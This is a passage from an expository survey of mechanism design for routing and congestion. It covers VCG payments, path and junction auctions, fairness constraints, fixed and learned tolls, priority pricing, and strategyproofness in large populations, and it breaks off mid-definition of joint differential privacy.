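Standard VCG payments require computing a new plan for each agent, with that agent removed. The second and third mechanisms instead reuse the list of plans the operator has already calculated. For each agent, they keep its path in every plan but leave its welfare out of the totals, then find the plan with the highest total for the other agents. The payments therefore need no new path searches.

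The payments in the table above follow this rule. With B, A, C as the chosen order, the vehicles pay 0, 7 and 0 dollars. If the operator instead removed each vehicle in turn and let those behind it move up, A would pay 1 dollar, B would pay 7 and C would pay 2. Truth-telling is best under both rules because each comparison depends only on the other vehicles' reports.

This rule also ensures that no agent loses by taking part. An agent's utility equals the total welfare in the chosen plan minus the other agents' welfare in the plan that is best for those others. The chosen plan has at least as much total welfare as the plan that is best for the others. The agent's own welfare in that second plan can't be negative, because the agent can refuse a trip that costs more than it is worth. The agent's utility is therefore at least zero.

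Keeping the payments this simple wastes some space. When an agent refuses its trip, the second and third mechanisms still keep its path clear of lower-priority agents. If they released the space, the refusal would help other agents, and the payments would no longer be so simple.

### How much the random orders achieve

At the three-vehicle bottleneck, a random order costs 11 dollars on average and the best order costs 6. If the operator picks the cheaper of two randomly drawn orders, the average falls to 9 dollars. With three draws it is 8, and with ten it is about 6.3.

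Sampling works less well for long queues. Suppose delay costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 dollars a minute. The best order then cuts the total delay cost by about a third compared with a random order. The best of 100 random orders cuts it by only about 8 percent for a queue of 100 vehicles, and by less than 3 percent for 1,000 vehicles. In a long queue, good and bad placements largely cancel out, so almost every random order has about the same total cost. Drawing 10,000 orders instead of 100 raises the saving for 100 vehicles only from about 8 to 13 percent.

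Friedrich and colleagues tested their mechanisms on four standard maps. Each test used 100 problem instances, and the third mechanism drew 100 orders in the main comparison.

| Map | Size | Most agents | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with random obstacles | 32 × 32 | 3,000 | 1 hour |
| Small video-game map | 81 × 65 | 1,000 | 1 hour |
| Large video-game map | 256 × 257 | 1,500 | 1.5 hours |
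| Paris | 256 × 256 | 1,500 | 1.5 hours |

The first map has room for far fewer than 3,000 vehicles at once, so many have to wait in their garages. The baseline, which Friedrich and colleagues call first-come, first-served, was a single random priority order without payments. It is strategyproof because it ignores reports. They describe it as the best existing mechanism for large problems and note that European Union rules for drone traffic use first-come, first-served.

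The optimal mechanism achieved the highest welfare but timed out as the number of agents grew. Exhaustive search over priorities gave up optimality but timed out at similar numbers of agents, so it scaled little better. Choosing among 100 random priority orders scaled to many more agents and still achieved higher welfare than the baseline. In three-dimensional versions of the first and last maps, it solved every instance with up to thousands of agents.

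The size of the improvement depends heavily on the assumed costs. Friedrich and colleagues drew trip values uniformly from 0 to 1 and set costs so that almost every agent would gain from a near-shortest path. They could make the advantage over the baseline as large as they liked by choosing more unequal costs. Welfare is trip value minus delay costs, so when delays use up most of the value, a small saving in costs can raise welfare by a large percentage.

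Reports hardly matter where vehicles rarely get in each other's way. In the three-dimensional Paris map, even the optimal mechanism was only slightly better than a random order, so an operator with that much airspace could reasonably skip reports and payments.

With 1,810 agents on the grid with random obstacles, the great majority of payments were zero or very small. Friedrich and colleagues take this as a sign that agents cause one another little delay, but the payment rule that needs less computation would produce many zeros anyway. Under that rule, an agent pays only if leaving out its welfare would change which plan is best, and one agent among 1,810 will rarely do that when there are only 100 plans. In the example above, vehicle A paid nothing even though it made C wait a minute longer. Small payments are therefore a poor measure of congestion, though they may make the mechanism easier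 to accept.

### Auctions for whole paths

Agents can also bid for paths directly. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding as a Combinatorial Auction* (Amir, Sharon and Stern, 2015) treats each point at each moment as an item for sale. A path is then a bundle of items, and two agents collide only if their bundles share an item or if they swap places.

In one of their examples, agent 1 can go through X at a cost of 2.5 or Y at a cost of 2, and agent 2 can go through Y at a cost of 2 or Z at a cost of 2.7. Only one of them can use Y. The best assignment gives Y to agent 2, for a total cost of 4.5. Without payments, agent 1 can get Y by exaggerating its cost of going through X. With VCG payments, agent 1 would have to pay the 0.7 this adds to agent 2's cost, so its own total would rise from 2.5 to 2.7.

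A sealed-bid VCG auction would require each agent to bid on every path it might take, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with their length. Amir and colleagues therefore use iBundle, a multi-round auction that David Parkes designed in 1999.

1. All prices start at zero, and each agent bids on the paths with the lowest sum of travel cost and price.
2. The operator provisionally picks the combination of non-colliding bids that brings in the most money.
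3. It raises the prices of the paths that unsuccessful agents bid on.
4. The auction ends when every agent has a path or when all agents repeat their bids.

Agents start with their shortest paths and consider longer ones only as prices rise. If the price steps are small enough and agents always bid for what is best for them at current prices, the auction finds the optimal assignment. Bidding this way is an agent's best strategy if the others do the same, which is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness. Amir and colleagues explain that the basic version they describe is strategyproof only in some situations, and that ensuring strategyproofness in general would require an extended version.

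In most of the reported tests, iBundle was faster than conflict-based search but slower than another optimal algorithm. It must still solve a hard problem in every round to determine the provisional winners. Friedrich and colleagues report that a later variant was faster but no longer strategyproof.

Bidding on paths lets agents express more than a cost per minute. An ambulance with a deadline, for example, can bid much less for any path that would make it late. In Friedrich and colleagues' mechanisms, agents report only two numbers, which is simpler but leaves out deadlines. The researchers say their approach can handle other kinds of cost, provided that an agent's cost doesn't depend on what the others are assigned.

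### Auctions at each junction

A simpler approach is to resolve conflicts where they arise. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) describes an auction by Vasirani and Ossowski in which drivers bid for the space and time they need to cross a single junction. An extension to several junctions aims to reduce the burden on everyone else when drivers with a high value of time get priority. In 2021, Das and colleagues developed a scheme for robots that runs a separate VCG auction at each junction of a grid. *SOCIALMAPF* (2022) also uses auctions to resolve collisions and presents the method as strategyproof and optimal.

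Friedrich and colleagues object that the analysis in *SOCIALMAPF* considers only agents that look no further than their next move. An agent that plans its whole trip may do better by lying.

Suppose an auction at each junction decides which of two vehicles goes first. The winner pays the other's bid, and the loser waits a minute. Vehicle A, which loses 6 dollars per minute of delay, meets B at the first of two junctions. B loses 4 dollars a minute and turns off after that junction. If A bids honestly, it beats B and pays 4 dollars. At the second junction it meets D, which loses 9 dollars a minute, so A loses the auction and waits. Its total cost is 4 + 6 = 10 dollars.

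If A bids 3 dollars at the first junction, B goes first and A waits a minute. By the time A reaches the second junction, D has gone, so A drives straight through. Its total cost is 6 dollars, and it finishes at the same time as before. With separate auctions, bidding honestly means A pays to arrive early at the second junction, where it has to wait anyway. Honest bidding also delays B without benefiting anyone, so the total delay costs 10 dollars, compared with 6 when A lies. An operator that planned both junctions together would let B go first without A having to lie.

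Even so, junction auctions need little computing and can handle vehicles that arrive unexpectedly. The incentive to lie also weakens if vehicles can't predict which others they will meet next. But a company whose trucks cross the same junctions every morning could learn when it would gain by underbidding.

Replacing auctions with first-come, first-served doesn't necessarily remove misreports either. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2018) studies two vehicles that each report when they want to cross a junction. The vehicle that reports the earlier time crosses at that time, and the other follows as soon as the junction is clear. Each wants to cross as close as possible to its preferred time.

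Suppose two vehicles prefer to cross a junction at seconds 10 and 11, and each needs it for 4 seconds. If both report truthfully, the second vehicle waits until second 14, which is 3 seconds late. If it instead reports second 9 and can get there by then, it crosses only 2 seconds early and pushes the first vehicle back to second 13. The first vehicle may then report an even earlier time to protect its place. Sayin and colleagues describe a strategyproof rule for this case, but only for two vehicles. The baseline in Friedrich and colleagues' tests avoids the problem because it draws the order at random instead of taking it from the reports.

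### Adding fairness

The assignment with the highest total welfare may give some agents very long detours. *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (Anand, Ali and Banerjee, 2026) criticises Friedrich and colleagues' mechanisms for this and limits the choice to plans that meet a fairness standard. One standard is to cap the difference in welfare between any two agents, and another is to make the worst-off agent as well off as possible. The paper's algorithms find collision-free plans, discard the unfair ones and choose the remaining plan with the highest total welfare.

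The faster of the two algorithms took at most about 3 seconds on average in the tests, while the slower took up to 92 seconds on the largest map. The tests measured running time and how often the algorithms found a solution, but did not measure what agents could gain by lying.

Anand and colleagues state that their mechanism is strategyproof but give no proof, and there are two reasons to doubt it. The first is that an agent's welfare depends on its cost per step, which only the agent knows, so the operator has to judge fairness from reports. An agent can exaggerate its cost to make a plan it dislikes look unfair to it, which removes the plan from the list. The maximal-in-range proof requires a fixed list, so it doesn't apply when the list depends on reports.

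The second reason is the payment rule, which would be a problem even with a fixed list. An agent pays the lowest report that would have got it the same path, multiplied by the number of steps in the path. Suppose an agent's true cost is 4 dollars a step, and it gets a five-step path if it reports more than 3 dollars a step and a seven-step path otherwise. If it reports honestly, its travel costs are 5 × 4 = 20 dollars and it pays 5 × 3 = 15, for a total of 35. If it reports 2 dollars, its travel costs are 7 × 4 = 28 dollars and it pays nothing, because even a report of zero would have got it the longer path, so lying saves it 7 dollars.

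The operator should charge only for the two steps that the agent saves, as in the truck example. The payment would then be 2 × 3 = 6 dollars, and honesty would cost the agent 26 dollars, compared with 28 for lying. An operator could also combine fairness with a fixed list by judging plans on facts that agents can't misreport, such as how many steps longer each path is than the shortest one.

### Dividing up a landing corridor

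In Chakrabarti and Dixit's mechanism for aircraft in a landing corridor, the planner approximates the best assignment in three stages.

1. It calculates collision-free paths for all the aircraft from their reported costs.
2. It places boundaries between the aircraft along these paths. Each aircraft's preferred position for a boundary is calculated separately, and the planner averages the two positions for each pair.
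3. It fixes the resulting corridors, and each aircraft plans its own path inside its corridor.

An aircraft's report affects the first-stage paths, and therefore which corridors the planner can choose from later. Averaging the boundaries may also fail to minimize total cost. The mechanism is therefore not maximal-in-range, which fits the finding that aircraft sometimes gained by lying.

The hundredfold exaggerations in the simulations raised the group's total true cost by only about 0.9 percent on average. With honest reports, the full three-stage method's total cost was only 0.02 to 0.04 percent lower than that of the simpler versions Chakrabarti and Dixit tested. Payments therefore had a much larger effect on what an aircraft could gain by lying than the refined corridors had on total cost.

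Computing time is a more immediate obstacle. To calculate payments, the planner repeats its work without each aircraft in turn, which takes 17 optimization runs for three aircraft and 37 for five. The central calculation took 147 seconds for three aircraft, 347 for four and 924 for five. In the three-aircraft example, the landings were only about 20 seconds away, so the planner would need the reports well in advance. A fixed list of corridor layouts would remove the incentive to lie and avoid the repeated runs, but only if the list contained good layouts for the traffic that turned up.

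## Tolls that work without reports

Unlike all the mechanisms so far, a toll doesn't require agents to report their delay costs. The operator posts the same price for everyone who uses a road, and each agent decides whether the time saved is worth the money. Agents have no report to falsify, and the operator doesn't need to know which of them are in a hurry.

In the two-road example, the second road saves half an hour when half the drivers use it. That half hour is worth 15 dollars to drivers who lose 30 dollars per hour of delay and 5 dollars to those who lose 10. Suppose the operator charges 10 dollars for the second road and nothing for the first.

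| | Second road: delay cost + toll | First road |
|---|---|---|
| 30-dollar driver | 15 + 10 = 25 | 30 |
| 10-dollar driver | 5 + 10 = 15 | 10 |

Both kinds of driver choose the road a fully informed operator would have assigned them. Any toll from 5 to 15 dollars has this effect, and no other split of the traffic can last. If more than half the drivers took the second road, some of them would be 10-dollar drivers saving less than 5 dollars' worth of time, and they would switch to avoid the toll. If fewer than half took it, some 30-dollar drivers on the first road would switch because they could save more than 15 dollars' worth of time. The average delay cost falls from 20 dollars to 12.50, the lowest possible.

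A toll slightly outside the range raises the average delay cost only slightly. At 4 dollars, 10-dollar drivers join the second road until it carries 60 percent of the traffic, and the average delay cost is 13.6 dollars. At 18 dollars, the second road carries only 40 percent, and the average is 12.8 dollars.

The operator can also refund the toll revenue equally to all drivers. If 500 of the 1,000 drivers pay a toll of 6 dollars, each driver gets back 3 dollars. A 30-dollar driver then bears 15 + 6 − 3 = 18 dollars instead of 30, and a 10-dollar driver bears 10 − 3 = 7 instead of 10, so everyone gains. Equal refunds rewarded lies about delay cost at the three-vehicle bottleneck, but here drivers report nothing, and paying the toll raises a driver's own refund by only 0.6 cents.

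### The marginal-cost toll

Economists usually set the toll equal to the harm that one more user does to the others:

toll = extra delay per added user × sum of the delay costs of those on the road.

A driver joins the road if the time saved is worth more to them than this toll. Since the toll equals the delay cost they impose on other drivers, they join exactly when doing so lowers the total delay cost.

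When 500 of the 1,000 drivers take the second road, one more vehicle delays each of them by 3.6 seconds. That delay costs a driver who values time at 30 dollars an hour 3 cents, so the toll is 500 × 0.03 = 15 dollars, the top of the range that works. If all 500 valued their time at 10 dollars an hour, the formula would give 5 dollars, so the toll can't be calculated from the number of vehicles alone.

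*Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2004) derives a similar price for a computer network, where a delay harms a videoconference more than an e-mail. The price per unit of bandwidth is the total extra delay cost to everything in progress at that moment. The sender of an e-mail therefore pays for slowing down the videoconference, even though the e-mail can wait.

When drivers' delay costs differ, marginal-cost tolls don't guarantee the best assignment. Suppose each road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it. If half of each kind of driver takes each road, each trip takes 30 minutes, each toll is 10 dollars, and nobody has a reason to switch. The average delay cost is 10 dollars.

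The operator could do better by reserving one road for 30-dollar drivers and limiting it to 5/12 of all traffic. That road would take 25 minutes and the other 35, and the average delay cost would fall to about 9.58 dollars. The formula would then give tolls of 12.50 dollars on the faster road and 7.50 dollars on the slower one, and again nobody would want to switch. To get this result, the operator has to deliberately make one road faster and more expensive, like an express lane.

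### How the toll relates to VCG payments

In a large population, VCG charges almost the same as the toll. If one 30-dollar driver had stayed at home, the other 499 on the second road would each have saved 3 cents' worth of time. The driver's VCG payment is therefore 499 × 0.03 = 14.97 dollars, compared with a toll of 15 dollars. Drivers on the first road pay nothing under either scheme.

Sandholm explains why the VCG payment and the toll converge. A VCG payment covers everything that an agent's report changes for the others, including where the operator sends them. When each agent is negligible, one report doesn't change how many of the others take each road. The payment then covers only the delay that the agent causes on its own road, which is also what the toll charges for.

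With few agents, the marginal-cost toll can differ greatly from the VCG payment. In the earlier example with three drivers who lose 6, 5 and 4 dollars a minute, the 6-dollar driver's VCG payment was 28 dollars, for taking the 4-dollar driver's place. The marginal-cost formula gives 15 dollars because it includes only the delay to the 5-dollar driver.

Suppose the operator charges 20 dollars. Any two of the three drivers would pay that to share the road and save 7 minutes each. The third would then stay off, since joining would save only 3 minutes, so the road goes to whichever two drivers were there first. A toll between 28 and 35 dollars would leave only the best pair, but to find that range the operator has to know the delay costs that drivers would have reported under VCG.

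*Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2005) shows that the difference between VCG and tolls is general. Both make agents pay for the harm they cause, but VCG charges them for the effect of their reports, while a toll charges them for the effect of their actions.

Large agents cause a different problem. Suppose one company owns 100 of the 500 vehicles with a delay cost of 30 dollars an hour. Each vehicle it sends on the second road delays its others there, so the company already bears part of the cost, and a toll of 15 dollars charges it for that part again. If it sends all 100 vehicles on the second road, each saves 15 dollars' worth of time and pays 15, so the company gains nothing. If it sends 50, each saves 16.50 and pays 15, for a total gain of 75 dollars. The company therefore sends only 50, which leaves the second road underused.

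VCG would charge the company only for delaying the other 400 vehicles, or 12 dollars per vehicle, and the company would then send all 100 of its vehicles. The loss is small in this case, since the total saving falls from 7,500 dollars to 7,425. Any toll from 5 to 12 dollars would also avoid this loss.

### Setting a toll in advance

To calculate the toll beforehand, the operator must know how many agents want to travel, how delay grows with traffic, and how delay costs vary in the population. It doesn't need to know any particular agent's delay cost.

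Misjudging drivers' delay costs can matter more than misjudging their share of the traffic. On the two roads, a toll of 15 dollars is still right if 30-dollar drivers make up 40 or 60 percent of the traffic instead of half. But if those drivers lose only 20 dollars an hour, the same toll keeps half of them off the second road, and the operator achieves only three quarters of the possible saving.

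*Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2003) studies fixed tolls when the operator knows the population's mix of time and money preferences. It aims to minimize total travel time, counting every driver's minute equally. This makes it harder to justify charging everyone the same toll. If a driver delays others by a total of 10 minutes, the toll must matter to them as much as losing 10 minutes of their own time, so a driver who values time three times as much as another would have to pay three times the toll. Earlier work charged drivers different tolls in this way, which required knowing how much each driver valued time.

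Cole and colleagues prove that one toll per road is enough to minimize total travel time in any network where all traffic has the same origin and destination, provided that everyone cares at least a little about money. They define a rule that turns any set of tolls into a better one, then use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that the rule leaves some set of tolls unchanged. Those tolls produce the lowest total travel time.

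This argument doesn't show how to find the tolls, but Cole and colleagues give an efficient method for a finite number of driver types and delays that grow at a steady or increasing rate. The method describes all the tolls that work with a list of linear inequalities, so the operator can pick the cheapest. For the two roads, the only requirement is that the toll on the second be between 5 and 15 dollars higher than the toll on the first.

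In some networks, even the lowest tolls that work are extremely high. Refunds would offset some of the cost, but Cole and colleagues assume that refunds are impractical.

### Tolls that follow the traffic

An operator that doesn't know what agents want can adjust the toll as it observes their behavior. Sandholm's *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* proposes charging each driver for the delay they add for others in current traffic, even if that traffic is far from optimal. The operator needs to know how delay on each street depends on the number of vehicles, but not how much drivers value their trips.

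Like Rosenthal's proof that congestion games have an equilibrium, the argument uses a single quantity that tracks each driver's gain from switching. With Sandholm's toll, that quantity is social welfare, so when a driver switches to a better option, the driver's gain after tolls equals the total gain to everyone. Social welfare therefore keeps rising as drivers pursue their own interests, even if they react slowly and never predict what others will do.

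Traffic could still stop improving at a pattern that is better than similar patterns but not the best overall. Sandholm rules this out for road networks where delay grows at a steady or increasing rate with traffic. The result also holds when drivers choose when to leave. In that case, early drivers can delay late ones but not the reverse, and without tolls the traffic might never settle into a stable pattern.

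But the drivers in these road models all lose the same amount per minute of delay. They may differ in how much they value a trip or when they prefer to travel, because those differences don't affect the harm done by one more vehicle. If each driver's delay cost per minute is private, the operator can't calculate the toll from a vehicle count.

Even when the delay costs are known, the toll doesn't always lead traffic to the best pattern. Sandholm's 2004 paper states that traffic also reaches the best pattern in the computer network, where activities differ in delay cost. The two identical roads, treated as two time slots, are a counterexample. The even split is an equilibrium under the toll, so traffic can stay there even though a better pattern exists. A small disturbance might move it away.

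The 2005 paper deals with multiple equilibria by letting agents occasionally choose badly. These mistakes move the group away from poor equilibria more easily than from the best one, so in the long run the group spends nearly all its time at the best one. Getting there could take too long to be useful on a road where traffic patterns change every season.

Sandholm also compares tolls with asking for reports. With reports, the operator has to collect them, compute an assignment and punish drivers who ignore it, since a driver assigned a longer route may take the short one instead. With a toll, drivers choose their own routes, and if new commuters move to the area, the toll adjusts without new reports. However, reports give the best assignment immediately and work in a wider range of problems.

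### Tolls learned from vehicle counts

Jalota, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences*, allow for private differences in delay cost, but simplify how roads work. Travel time on each road stays constant until the road is full. The operator knows each road's capacity and counts vehicles. After each period it sets

new toll = old toll + step × (vehicles − capacity),

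or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose the second road takes half an hour for up to 500 vehicles, and the step is 0.6 cents. With no toll, all 1,000 drivers choose it, which is 500 too many, so the toll rises to 3 dollars. All of them return the next day, because even the 10-dollar drivers save 5 dollars' worth of time, and the toll rises to 6 dollars. Now the 10-dollar drivers leave and 500 vehicles remain, so the toll stays at 6 dollars, which the operator found without learning anyone's delay cost.

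When every tolled road is exactly full and no road is overfull, the drivers' choices give the lowest total delay cost that the capacities allow. The proof has three steps.

1. Each driver has chosen the option with the lowest delay cost plus tolls, so no other assignment can lower the sum of delay costs and tolls over all drivers.
2. No other assignment that respects the capacities can raise more toll revenue at these prices, because the tolled roads are already full.
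3. If another assignment had a lower total delay cost, its sum of delay costs and tolls would also be lower, which contradicts the first step.

In the full model, trips and delay costs vary at random from one period to the next. Jalota and colleagues compare the learned tolls with an operator that knows everything in advance. The expected total gap between the two over T periods grows at most in proportion to √T, so the average gap per period shrinks toward zero. With a hundred times as many periods, the guaranteed limit on the average gap falls to a tenth. No method can improve on this rate. The number of vehicles above capacity has the same kind of limit.

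The tests used a model of the road network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with delay costs from about 5 to 100 dollars an hour. In long runs, the learned tolls led to a lower total delay cost than fixed tolls calculated from each group's average delay cost, and they did better at keeping roads within capacity. Most roads ended up with no toll, and the highest tolls were between about 2.40 and 2.70 dollars. A crude rule that moved each toll up or down by 10 cents did nearly as well, although it left some roads up to 8 percent over capacity.

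The results somewhat overstate how well the learned tolls work. In one test, the tolls achieved a lower delay cost than the supposed minimum because they let more vehicles onto some roads than the capacity allowed, and the model adds no delay for that. The model also treats capacity as fixed. On a road that slows down gradually, the operator has to choose a capacity, and the right choice depends on the delay costs that the method was meant to do without. A large fleet might also lower the toll by staying away for a few days, which a single driver couldn't do.

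Operators could instead set charges from a forecast of demand, but this can be fragile. Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms*, study operators that steer traffic by making some roads more costly to use, and they count the added cost as a loss. They show that if a mechanism gives the best possible result whenever the forecast is exactly right, then in the worst case even a tiny forecasting error eliminates the whole improvement. They avoid this problem only for networks where all traffic has the same origin and destination. The result doesn't carry over directly to tolls, because the operator can refund them.

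### Menus of price and priority

A toll can also sort agents in a queue if the operator sells several levels of priority. Suppose the operator charges 7 dollars for the first place at the three-vehicle bottleneck, 2 dollars for the second and nothing for the third.

| Place | A (loses 6 a minute) | B (loses 4) | C (loses 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 + 7 = 7 | 0 + 7 = 7 | 0 + 7 = 7 |
| Second | 6 + 2 = 8 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
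| Third | 12 + 0 = 12 | 8 + 0 = 8 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

Each vehicle picks the place it should have. For that to happen, the first place must cost 4 to 6 dollars more than the second, and the second 1 to 4 dollars more than the third. VCG gets these limits from the reports, while an operator that posts a menu of prices has to know them roughly in advance.

Haim Mendelson and Seungjin Whang worked out such a menu in *Optimal incentive-compatible priority pricing for the M/M/1 queue* (1990). An M/M/1 queue has one server, random arrivals and random service times. The operator knows the delay cost, average service time and demand of each class of user, but not which class a particular user belongs to. If the price of each priority level equals the delay cost its buyer is expected to impose on others, users choose the right priorities, and the right number of them join the queue.

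For example, suppose vehicles take an average of one minute each to pass a bottleneck. Every ten minutes, an average of eight vehicles arrive, four that lose $6 per minute of delay and four that lose $1. If the first group has priority but can't interrupt a vehicle that is already passing, its vehicles wait 1 minute 20 seconds on average and the others wait 6 minutes 40 seconds. The expected harm to others is about $30.44 for a vehicle with priority and $20.67 for one without.

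Priority therefore costs about 9.80 dollars extra and saves 5 minutes 20 seconds. That time is worth 32 dollars to an urgent vehicle and 5.33 dollars to any other, so only urgent vehicles buy priority. Even a vehicle without priority pays a high toll, because the bottleneck is busy 80 percent of the time and one more vehicle delays many others.

These prices are designed for an operator that wants to maximize welfare. Maglaras, Yao and Zeevi (2013), in *Optimal Price and Delay Differentiation in Queueing Systems*, show that an operator that wants to maximize revenue may deliberately delay customers who pay less, so that impatient ones pay more to avoid the wait. With two types of customer, this raises revenue only if there is spare capacity, but with more types it can do so even when there is none. For an operator that maximizes welfare in a large system, a single class of service is almost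 as good as the best menu.

### Freight drivers who declare their value of time

*Personalized Pareto-Improving Pricing-and-Routing Schemes for Near-Optimum Freight Routing* (Papadopoulos, Kordonis and colleagues, 2019) combines a menu with central control of routes. Truck drivers state their origin and destination and pick their value of time from a fixed list. A coordinator then assigns each driver a route and a payment.

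The scheme sets payments so that three conditions hold.

- A driver does best on average by picking their true value of time.
- No driver expects to be worse off than if all drivers chose their own routes.
- Payments by drivers and payments to drivers cancel out on average.

Equal refunds met the second condition on the two roads, but in a larger network they may leave some drivers worse off because some trips incur higher tolls than others. Payments that depend on the trip and the declared value of time can correct for this. In simulations, truck drivers had much lower expected travel times and costs under this scheme than under tolls with equal refunds, and other traffic was not harmed.

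Finding the best payments is a hard optimization problem, so Papadopoulos and colleagues also give an approximate version that keeps all three properties. The coordinator still needs to know how likely each level of demand is for every trip and value of time. The model treats each driver's effect on traffic as negligible, so a haulage company that declares values for hundreds of trucks might profit from lying in ways a single driver couldn't.

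### Flat tolls and real schemes

A toll set by the marginal-cost formula would change with traffic throughout the day. Suppose that at night only 50 drivers of each kind use the two roads. If all 100 take the second road, one more vehicle adds delay worth 2 dollars in total, so the marginal-cost toll falls from 15 dollars by day to 2 at night. But a flat toll of 8 dollars gives the best assignment at both times. By day it falls within the range that works, 5 to 15 dollars, and at night even the 10-dollar drivers save 9 dollars' worth of time, so they pay the toll. A flat toll of 15 dollars would keep them off an almost empty road and lose about a fifth of the possible night-time saving.

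The toll doesn't have to be exact in this example because there are only two delay costs and they are far apart. If delay costs were spread evenly, any change in the toll would move some drivers from one road to the other.

*Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub, 2026) measures how much worse a flat toll performs than the best time-varying toll in a model of the morning rush. Commuters want to pass a bottleneck at different times and can take public transport instead. Without a toll, a queue grows until waiting in it is as bad as travelling at a less convenient time or taking public transport. The best time-varying toll charges drivers at each moment the value of the time they would have lost in the queue, so they pay money instead of waiting. A flat toll can't vary this way, but if it makes driving cost about as much as public transport, any queue that forms leads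 drivers to switch.

One analysis compares the flat toll that raises the most revenue with the best time-varying tolls. Even in the worst case, the flat toll raises at least half of the maximum revenue, and if transit is not much worse than driving, the total cost of travel is at most twice the minimum. In simulations based on New York and the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, flat tolls raised roughly 80 to 90 percent of the maximum revenue, and total cost was at most 8 to 25 percent above the minimum under realistic conditions. Under the conditions that correspond to the tolls now charged at the two sites, a flat toll raises about 97 percent of the maximum revenue, and total cost is less than 1 percent above the minimum.

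New York's toll, which began in January 2025, is far from the formula. Drivers pay a fixed fee to enter the zone during peak periods. A driver who parks after two blocks pays the same as one who drives around the zone all afternoon, and the fee doesn't rise when an accident blocks an avenue. One of the scheme's stated aims is to raise money for public transport, so the fee isn't meant only to match the harm each car does. Traffic has still sped up since the toll began.

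Other schemes come closer. The toll on the I-10 express lanes in Los Angeles changes every five minutes, and Singapore's new system is meant to allow real-time prices on individual roads.

The 2026 results give a city little reason to copy Singapore, but the model assumes that all commuters lose the same amount per minute of waiting and differ only in when they want to travel. The small losses therefore show that a flat toll can keep the number of cars about right, but not that it lets the most urgent trips through first.

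## Mechanisms that are nearly truthful in large populations

An operator that sets tolls without reports must know the demand in advance or learn it over many periods. It could instead ask agents where or when they want to travel and calculate tolls from their answers. But agents might then lie to lower the tolls or to steer others out of their way. VCG payments would prevent this, but they require a lot of computation and a separate charge for each agent. Two simpler schemes charge everyone the same toll for the same road or time. Agents may still gain by lying under these schemes, but the gain is small when there are many agents.

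### Two weaker standards

A mechanism is *approximately strategyproof* if no agent can gain more than a known small amount g by misreporting, whatever the others report:

u(c, R) ≥ u(r, R) − g for every agent, every r and every R.

If g is 5 cents, few drivers will bother to work out a profitable lie.

Some mechanisms fail even this standard but still give agents little reason to lie. Suppose the operator auctions 500 places on the second road to 1,000 drivers, and everyone who gets a place pays the lowest winning report. A place is worth 15 dollars to half the drivers and 5 dollars to the other half. If everyone is honest, the 15-dollar drivers get the places and pay 15 dollars each. If one of them reports 5.01 dollars, that driver still gets a place, and the price drops to 5.01 dollars for all 500. The driver who lied gains 9.99 dollars, and would gain just as much with a million drivers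 and half a million places.

But the driver earns this much by lying only because the number of 15-dollar drivers exactly equals the number of places. The lie helps only if exactly 499 of the other 999 drivers are 15-dollar drivers. If each of them is equally likely to be of either kind, the probability of this is about 2.5 percent, so the driver gains about 25 cents on average by lying. With a million drivers, the average gain is less than 1 cent.

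Azevedo and Budish (2016), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, propose a standard for large populations. A mechanism is *strategyproof in the large* if, in the limit as the number of agents grows, reporting truthfully is best for an agent that regards the others' reports as independent random draws. This must hold for every distribution that gives every possible report a positive probability. In effect, truthful reporting must be best for an agent that can't influence prices.

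Auctions with a single price are nearly truthful in large populations, but auctions in which winners pay their own reports are not. In the second kind, a driver who expects reports just above 5 dollars to win a place will report about that much, even if their true delay cost is higher, however many other drivers there are. Giving priority for free to the drivers who report the highest delay costs also fails to make reports nearly truthful, however long the queue is.

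According to Azevedo and Budish, the mechanisms that people are known to manipulate in large real markets fail even this weaker standard. They also describe a case where the standard was good enough in practice. In 2013, the Wharton business school adopted a course-allocation mechanism that is strategyproof only in the large, and told students to report honestly because one student among 1,600 can't influence the prices.

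### How one report can change everyone's route

A large population doesn't guarantee that each report has little effect. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, illustrate this with people who choose between the beach and the mountains and all like company. If everyone goes to the same place, those who prefer that place get a payoff of 10 and the rest get 5. Everyone going to the beach is an equilibrium, and so is everyone going to the mountains, because nobody wants to go somewhere alone.

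Suppose a rule sends everyone to the place that fewer people say they prefer. If 501 people prefer the mountains and 500 prefer the beach, and all report truthfully, everyone goes to the beach. But if one person who prefers the mountains claims to prefer the beach, everyone goes to the mountains, and the liar's payoff rises from 5 to 10. A single report can therefore change where all 1,001 people go, even though one person's choice of destination hardly affects anyone else.

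More sensible rules can also change the toll sharply in response to a small change in the reports. In the two-road example, any toll from 5 to 15 dollars produces the best split of traffic, so an algorithm that looks for a suitable toll might return 15 dollars for one set of reports and 5 dollars for another that differs by a single trip. Kearns and colleagues note that small changes to a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, can drastically change its solution.

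### A mediator that suggests routes

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Approximately Optimal Flow Using Truthful Mediators*, design a *mediator*, a service like a navigation app that can also set tolls. Each driver reports an origin and a destination. The mediator then sets a fixed toll for each road and suggests a route to each driver. Drivers may opt out, report a false trip or ignore the suggested route, but they still pay the toll on every road they use.

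The private information here is each driver's trip, not their delay cost. The model assumes that all drivers weigh delay against money the same way, so tolls can be expressed in minutes. A driver might report a false trip to lower the tolls on the roads they intend to use, or to make the mediator send other drivers elsewhere.

To prevent this, the mediator limits how much any one report can affect the others. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 to protect personal data, requires that changing one person's data barely changes the probability of any result. It can't apply to the full list of suggested routes because, as *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games* (2013) explains, a driver's route has to lead to the destination the driver reported, so it reveals the report.

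*Joint differential privacy* therefore limits only a driver's influence on what the others receive. Take any driver, any two trips s and s′ that the driver might report, and any set B of possible results for the other drivers, including their routes and tolls. The requirement is

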